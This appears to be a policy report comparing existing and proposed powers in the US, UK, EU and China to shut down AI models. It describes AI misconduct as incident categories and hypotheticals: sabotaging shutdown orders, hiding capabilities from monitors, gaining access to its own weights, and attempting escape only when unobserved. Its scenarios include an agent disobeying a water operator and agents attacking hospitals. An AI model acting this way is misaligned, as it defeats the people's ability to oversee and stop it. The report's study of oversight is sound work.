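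Customers had little protection. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for customers' losses, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a British law firm's advice to businesses. Such terms make it cheaper for the developer to comply and leave much of the loss with customers who had no part in the dispute.

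Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would need a new law. Some people suspected a political motive because of Anthropic's existing quarrel with the Pentagon.

### Other powers a president or a court could use

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it has 120 days (until about the start of February 2027) to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. Its tasks include considering how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities. The table compares the main legal authorities that could be used to shut down an AI model, though their use for this purpose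 is mostly untested.

| Power | Whom it reaches | Can it stop domestic use? | Speed | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Companies exporting controlled items or releasing controlled technology to foreigners | Only as a side effect | Hours | Courts, afterwards |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Parties to dealings with a foreign country or national | Not if everyone involved is American | Fast once the president has declared an emergency | Courts and Congress, afterwards |
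| Defense Production Act | American companies | Indirectly, by redirecting work or chips | Unclear, since nobody has tried it | Courts, afterwards |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Whoever controls certain electronic devices | Possibly | Fast once the president has proclaimed an emergency | Courts and Congress, afterwards |
| Court injunction | The defendant and those acting with it | Yes | Hours or days for a temporary order | A judge beforehand, and higher courts on appeal |

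The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, but only in an emergency that comes at least substantially from abroad. If an American company's agent, running on American servers, attacked a hospital in Ohio, there might be no foreign threat or foreign transaction, and the Act would be of little use.

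The Act is more promising against a foreign customer or attacker. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and a president might not have to declare a new emergency. The Institute for Law & AI notes that President Biden relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks when he ordered identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and according to the Harvard essay, Fable and its answers arguably qualify.

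The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put certain contracts first. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials could in theory allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order the others to prioritise work other than dangerous models. That would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before it, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. It also would not necessarily switch off a model that was already running. Lawfare describes the Act's powers of compulsion as designed for "steel mills and tank factories" and poorly suited to a dispute about AI safeguards.

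Two other parts of the Act fit better. One lets the government demand information. Biden used it in an order, since rescinded, that made developers report on training and safety tests. The other protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause together or to set a common pace for larger training runs. This would partly answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, although a company that refused to join could still carry on.

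The Act is also an unreliable legal basis because Congress must keep renewing much of it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, though a few provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A separate bill, described in the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, proposed a further five-year extension.

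Section 706 of the Communications Act (also cited as section 606(c)) is the closest thing the president has to a domestic off-switch. In a war or national emergency, it lets him close or take control of devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a broad range of frequencies and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit such radiation, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the servers and data centres that AI developers use. But a court would have to accept that a law about navigational aids applies to AI data centres. The institute says that nobody has ever used the power and thinks its use for AI oversight is unlikely.

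**A court injunction** is the clearest way to stop purely domestic use. A state, a federal agency or an injured company can sue the developer and ask a judge to order it to stop. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and binds the defendant, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, which might include a cloud provider. A private applicant generally has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, and a judge could set a very large sum for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

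The Federal Trade Commission could bring such a case if a developer's conduct was unfair or deceptive and likely to harm consumers. It has already reached settlements that required companies to delete AI models developed with illegally collected data. Those settlements were in privacy and data cases, though, and commentators quoted by the Institute for Law & AI call the commission's power an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

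Anyone asking for an injunction needs a legal claim, evidence and, usually, an identifiable defendant. Hugging Face could not identify one until 20 July.

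## Proposed shutdown powers in the United States

Members of Congress and California officials have proposed giving governments a direct power to stop a dangerous AI model, so that they would not have to rely on a broad reading of an export rule or find grounds for a lawsuit. None of the proposals was law on 1 December 2026. The most detailed is a 15-page House bill with penalties and an appeal procedure, while another is an outline with no published bill. The proposals differ most on whether officials should give the order at all and how serious the danger must be first.

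### Who would have to keep a switch

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 giving new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would use them through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The details here come from the U.S. House of Representatives draft on Ted Lieu's website, dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. Press accounts of the introduced bill match the draft on the points they cover, with Anadolu Agency reporting the same coverage rules and triggers and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reporting the same penalties.

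The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices.
2. It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

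Anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. A model released in September 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if the bill counts each model's revenue separately, officials could not issue an order to its developer before January 2027. If the bill counts a company's models together, the largest developers would qualify immediately. The wording ("such technology") seems closer to the first reading. Under that reading, officials would have no power over a model in the months after its release, when people know least about how it behaves.

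The computing condition would also loosen over time. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied. The Secretary might be able to correct both problems, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Each update would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the relevance of a company's work to national security, and how developers release their weights.

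The bill would probably not cover a company that only publishes weights for download, since that company offers no hosted service. The bill could still cover a cloud company that ran the same model for paying customers.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring the gentler steps of a graduated response, so the final rules could omit them. The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but the government's voluntary standards for how to shut a system down are not due until 180 days after. The draft does not explicitly require companies to test their switches.

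### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
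- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives several examples of loss of control, none of which requires any damage. A system might disobey an instruction in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitor, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

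Suppose an agent at a water company raises the pressure in a main after an operator has told it not to, and the operator reverses the change a minute later. This is probably a covered incident, even if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Any order from the Secretary has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so suspending that one agent would be easier to defend than stopping the model for every customer.

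Suppose investigators learn that a customer is using a hosted model to plan a biological attack. The model is following its user's instructions and has hidden nothing, and nobody has died. A lawyer might argue that the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the definition seems written for disobedient systems rather than malicious customers. If that argument failed, the Secretary could not give an order until ten people had died. The bill does ask the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for when credible evidence suggests an incident may be coming, but the Secretary could not give an order at that stage.

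The sponsors have claimed more for the bill than its definitions clearly support. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents it as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic's models. In the Anthropic case, the official complaint about Fable 5 concerned what people could do with a jailbreak, and a weakness that nobody has yet exploited does not clearly fit any of the four definitions. The Hugging Face attack is also a doubtful fit because, as Broadband Breakfast notes, it began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

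### From an order to a court

If the bill became law, an emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and determines that an incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action.
3. The company preserves the weights and telemetry, notifies users and operators where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order. It has to do this "as soon as practicable", with no limit in hours.
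4. Officials audit the company's compliance, and the Secretary reports the order and the reasons for it to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it.

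A company that received an order at noon on a Monday and petitioned at the last moment might wait until the following Monday for an answer, and might still not get one. It could go to court sooner, since the draft does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Unlike a judge's temporary restraining order, the Secretary's order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for when the Secretary must lift it.

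The bill also gives only the company a right to appeal. A hospital whose software stopped working would receive notice if practicable, but the bill gives it no way to request an exception. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for individual orders.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the ordinary requirements and up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions. A company that only just qualified, with annual revenue of $500 million, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its models, or $137 million a day, the fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. Such a company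 might find it cheaper to pay for a few days than to shut down. A court order is probably the stronger threat. If the Secretary referred the case, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to order compliance.

One clause could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as though it had not happened. This is sensible for a late form or a faulty log, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

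Outsiders would learn about such failures mainly from the Secretary's report to Congress, which has no deadline. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit.

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll result doesn't measure how many voters want the Department of Homeland Security to control its use. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch, and the case for legislation rests more on the power to order its use.

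### Proposals that leave the decision to companies

The table compares the Kill Switch Act with six other proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Review | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred, with or without damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commercial systems above the cost and revenue thresholds | The Secretary, then an appeals court, while the order stands | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
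| California's SB 1047 | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | The developer | Expensive models that the developer controls | The state could sue over violations | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Left to the company | The developer | Advanced models sold in the United States | No official order to review | A senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | The federal government | Frontier models | Ordinary court review of agency decisions | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with revised text awaited |
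| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | The federal government | Frontier models | Sponsors promise due process | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The most powerful models | The judge decides beforehand | Circulated to lawmakers in October |
| California's November report | Strong evidence of a coming catastrophe or likely loss of control | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Large AI systems | For the legislature to settle | Recommendations, with legislation drafted |

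SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Under that bill, a full shutdown included stopping training, which the Kill Switch Act does not mention. Developers would have had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown on their own, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

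*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) recalls that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047, with complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". The expert report that followed the veto did not mention a kill switch, and California's next law, SB 53, did not create a shutdown power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises the law's duties as publishing safety frameworks and assessing and reporting catastrophic risks, backed by civil penalties.

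Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, returned to the idea of a compulsory switch controlled by companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and Representative Tom Kean's House bill of the same name is similar. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual stages but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

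According to Anews, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement, and that an open-ended one could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could further delay action. He had conceded that his bill was imperfect, but The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that he thought lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

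Defining the systems narrowly answers Paul's question fairly well. A prescription checker built on a small model would fall far below the thresholds in the Kill Switch Act. If it ran on a large developer's model, the developer, not the doctor, would have to build the switch. The doctor could still lose the service without warning, a problem Paul's committee could usefully have studied. Congress could have required the basic shutdown capability while the committee worked, since the requirement didn't depend on the study, or the study on the requirement.

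Kennedy's bill would require OpenAI to have a shutdown switch, but that would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the company could already stop its agents but did not understand what they were doing. The bill would help where a company had neglected to build any controls, but it would leave the decision to shut down with people who may bear only part of the harm from waiting.

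### Proposals that wait for a catastrophic danger

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Their bill makes an emergency power part of a larger system of oversight. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers, according to *frontier act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

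The Act distinguishes between what a company must report and what would justify emergency action. Trahan's summary defines a reportable "critical safety incident" as theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed evaluation and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The LessWrong forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that the emergency authority applies only when there is a catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or roughly $1 billion in damage.

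The same post raises a problem with requiring a report of every escape. A developer can reduce the number of reports by training a model not to attempt escapes, or by training it, perhaps by accident, to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress to an official counting reports. The Act's provision on deception may cover some cases of the second kind, if someone detects the deception.

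Anthropic's draft bill uses a similar threshold but gives the decision to a judge. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft, after Politico obtained a copy. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the trigger as a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about such a danger. To have the model suspended, the department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington.

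These thresholds differ from the Kill Switch Act's in timing as well as severity. The Kill Switch Act would probably allow an order in the water company example, where an agent disobeyed an instruction but did no damage, and Anthropic's draft would not. In the example of the customer planning a biological attack, Anthropic's draft would allow a judge to act before anyone died, while the Kill Switch Act might not allow an order at all. A bill that combined the two could permit mild measures after a harmless loss of control and stronger ones when a catastrophe was imminent.

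Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the government uses such a power. Its draft would also prohibit any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would seem to rule out a repeat of the Commerce Department's June order. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that reporters considered the thresholds high and pointed out that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it.

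In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" and says it is more than other leading developers have done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act may fall between these bills. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released its outline on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This would allow officials to act before any harm occurred, but how much danger counts as serious will depend on the legislative text. Beyer said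 the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

Senate negotiators have also considered a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that their draft would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies. Blocking a model's release is easier than stopping a model already in use, because no customer depends on it yet, but it does not help when a danger emerges later. In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, proposed a framework that relies on federal standards, continuous testing and audits before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* does not list a power to order a shutdown among the framework's parts.

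### California's recommendations

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would make a shutdown order the last resort in a system that begins during training. Four outside experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified containment protocols for shutting their models down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials would therefore have some evidence that a switch worked before ordering its use, which the Kill Switch Act does not guarantee.

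Limiting the state's emergency power to cases where a company refuses to act lets the developer, which knows the system better, act first, but "refuse" will need a careful definition. A company might agree to act and then take two days, or try to stop the model and fail. If officials had to wait for an outright refusal, they could not use the power when a cooperative company had lost control of its model.

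The report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Officials could impose a cap before anything had gone wrong, so it would work more like a speed limit than a kill switch. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, to help officials decide when to impose a cap, CalMatters reported.

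A proposed ballot initiative in California would go further by creating a permanent commission. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a system's capabilities. It would also issue annual certifications, which it could modify or revoke. These would be similar to a licence, which American AI developers do not currently need.

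### Whether federal law would override the states

California and the federal government could eventually both hold shutdown powers over the same company. Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, so a state order could stop a model for users in every state. A company might have to obey a California order to shut down a model that federal officials wanted to keep running, perhaps because the armed forces used it.

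Congress can prevent such conflicts through preemption, or overriding state laws with a federal one. The dispute is usually whether the federal standard should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to choose a floor, so that Congress would not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government rather than companies to set binding safety standards.

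The Kill Switch Act draft contains no general override of state AI laws. Lieu accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules, but he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the Senate draft that Stan described would override state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has moved between the two positions. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September Trahan's office confirmed that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released a new summary, under which the bill would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones.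 It is not clear whether Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, will support that version.

Anthropic's draft would override state rules on much the same subjects as the original FRONTIER Act. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". It does so only if the draft would not itself be a strong federal law.

Neither list of overridden subjects mentions emergency shutdown orders, so a California power might survive, but it could be hard to use. State officials would rely on incident reports and independent tests to learn that a model was dangerous, and Congress would have displaced the requirements for both. A court might also find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole.

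### Prospects after the November elections

Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same applies to the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had hoped that bill would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package.

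A new bill would go before a different Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post, and is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will enter the House and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

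The new majority may still struggle to agree on which department should hold the power. The Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would place its system in the Commerce Department. Different House committees handle the two bills, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their jurisdictions. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, could veto any bill that passed, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

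California may act sooner. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom wants the shutdown legislation passed before he leaves office in early January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law" if they miss that date.

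## Shutdown powers in Europe and China, and shutdown across borders

British MPs proposed an emergency shutdown power several weeks before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress. Their proposal mainly targeted data centres, while the American bills target AI companies. Targeting data centres suits Britain because most leading developers are foreign, but London has Europe's largest data-centre market.

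### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, wanted to add a "last-resort" power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential services from cyberattack. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, describes its work with him in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the clause. In a Commons debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel argued that Britain was not truly sovereign while it was helpless in an AI emergency on its own soil.

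UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The clause would not have created the power directly. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations under which the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

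1. There is a security or operational compromise of an important network or information system.
2. An AI system that a data centre has made available in Britain caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This test would have let the government act before anyone died, but only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network. It covered people misusing a model as well as a model acting on its own, so a criminal who used a model to break into the power grid could have triggered it. It would not have covered a customer who used a model to plan a biological attack, because no network would have been compromised.

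The definition of an available AI system also left a gap, because it covered only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the operators of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a company's internal test, as in the Hugging Face attack, would probably not have qualified. The Secretary of State could not have closed the data centre instead, because the definition of an emergency depended on the same condition.

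The clause was stronger on preparation. The regulations would have had to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel for receiving one, and hold regular exercises to check that they could carry it out. The House draft of the Kill Switch Act does not explicitly require any test. But the British clause did not say how often operators should hold the exercises or whether the exercises should include stopping a running model, so weak regulations might have let operators comply with just a phone call and a checklist.

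An operator that failed to meet these requirements would have committed an offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that such an offence had happened or might be about to, the regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel or change the measures, or to award compensation. The clause allowed this appeal only against action by officials, so an operator that obeyed an order would presumably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. The Secretary of State would also have had to explain any order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

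The Commons never voted on Sobel's clause. Parliament's page for the clause recorded "no decision" on 3 June, and MPs debated it alongside many others on 16 June, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three votes held that day, all on other amendments. The Commons then passed the bill.

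Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that a purely British block would achieve little while people in other countries could still build or use the same dangerous AI, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

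That is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone. If a model running in Virginia attacks a hospital in Leeds, closing a data centre in England will not stop it. But some of the dangerous copies might be in England, and an international shutdown would need a British authority able to shut them down. Other countries could make the same argument, and none would prepare if they all accepted it.

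### What the British government proposed instead

The government preferred a power to direct the customers of a risky supplier. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out "vendor-related directions", which the minister Baroness Lloyd proposed. If a water company's use of an AI service threatened national security, for example, the Secretary of State could tell the company to stop using the service or to disable it. The supplier could be foreign, and the water company might have to act outside Britain.

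This would protect the water company without the AI developer's cooperation, but the model would keep running for everyone else. This approach is also better suited to removing an untrustworthy supplier than to stopping an attack in progress. The government would first have to make regulations specifying which companies or types of company it could direct. Both Houses would normally have to approve these regulations, although the amendments refer to a separate procedure for urgent cases. The Secretary of State would also usually have to consult the company and the supplier, unless doing so would harm national security.

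The UK government went further in October. On 12 October it promised to explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities and ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Its cybersecurity centre and AI Security Institute were also studying how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help officials understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

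Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the October clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could apply to a developer because a British energy company used its model. She worries that developers will respond by withholding models from Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that, compared with the United States, companies already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Her concern is reasonable because Britain depends on foreign models, but inspection powers could also give officials the evidence they would need before asking another government to shut a model down. The clause was still a proposal when she wrote on 24 October.

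### Two provisions in the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with stopping AI systems in two ways. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to manage road traffic or sort emergency patients, to design them so that a person can supervise them. That person must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a traffic system, this might mean returning the signals to a fixed cycle before switching off the AI.

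Article 14 gives the stop button to the organisation using the system and does not let any official press it. It also isn't in force yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine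 in the Kill Switch Act.

Even so, Article 93 is probably too slow for an emergency that develops over hours. Before making a request, the Commission would normally need to collect information from the developer and might evaluate the model. It can also begin a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to fix the problem. None of these steps has an emergency deadline. A request could in principle come quickly, because the Commission may skip the dialogue and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. But if the developer refused, the Commission would have to set out its findings and hear the developer's reply before it could impose a fine, and Article 93 does not let officials switch off the servers in the meantime.

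Article 93 is more useful against a company that keeps selling a model with a known and persistent danger than against a cooperative developer, which might stop a model within an hour of a phone call from the European Commission even without it. Like the Act's duty to report incidents, the power may not cover unreleased models, and the Commission cannot use it to recall open weights.

National regulators have a separate power over AI systems that present a risk. They can order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall such a system within 15 working days or a shorter period they set, and can provisionally ban it if the operator does not take adequate action. This might stop a particular product fairly quickly, although the regulator would have to evaluate it first.

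### Binding rules and guidance in China

China's clearest binding rules on stopping a model concern illegal content and illegal use. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and report it. If a customer uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must take measures such as restricting, suspending or ending that customer's access. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

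These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which could mean blocking it. Like the British vendor directions, blocking protects domestic users but leaves the model running abroad.

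The government could also intervene through the network. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency, if the State Council decides on or approves them. Officials had already imposed such restrictions on a large scale before the law existed, when they cut off most internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months from July 2009.

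Chinese guidance deals more directly with human control. The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, state that people should have the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. In 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which advises organisations in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A second version in 2025 gave more attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Neither the norms nor the framework is law, and neither sets a penalty for companies without a working switch.

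Chinese companies still have good reason to follow official advice, because they need regulators' approval to offer many AI services to the public. The government could probably get a domestic company to stop a model very quickly, with fewer legal obstacles than an American official would face. But this authority doesn't mean that anyone has tested a shutdown procedure, and outsiders can learn little from the published rules about whether a shutdown would work.

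### An order against a model in three countries

Suppose a Californian company runs one model in rented data centres, where it controls 10,000 agents: 5,000 in Virginia, 3,000 in Ireland and 2,000 in England. Some of the agents begin to disable hospital computers in all three countries. The table assumes that the legal conditions for each order are met.

| Order | Legal status | Whom it binds | What it could stop | What could continue |
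|---|---|---|---|---|
| American order under the Kill Switch Act | Proposed | The company | All 10,000 agents, if the company controls its software abroad | Programs that the agents have started on other people's machines |
| British order under Sobel's clause | Not adopted | The operator of the English data centre | The 2,000 agents in England | The other 8,000 agents, including their attacks on British hospitals |
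| European Commission request under Article 93 | Law | The company, as a supplier to the EU market | The service to customers in the EU | The service to customers elsewhere, possibly from the Irish machines |

The orders reach different parts of the system because American control would apply to the company, British control would apply to the building, and European control applies to the market. The American order is the most powerful in this case because the company can send a stop command to its software wherever it runs. Commerce's June order against Anthropic had a similar worldwide effect. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited it in the June debate as a warning about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers.

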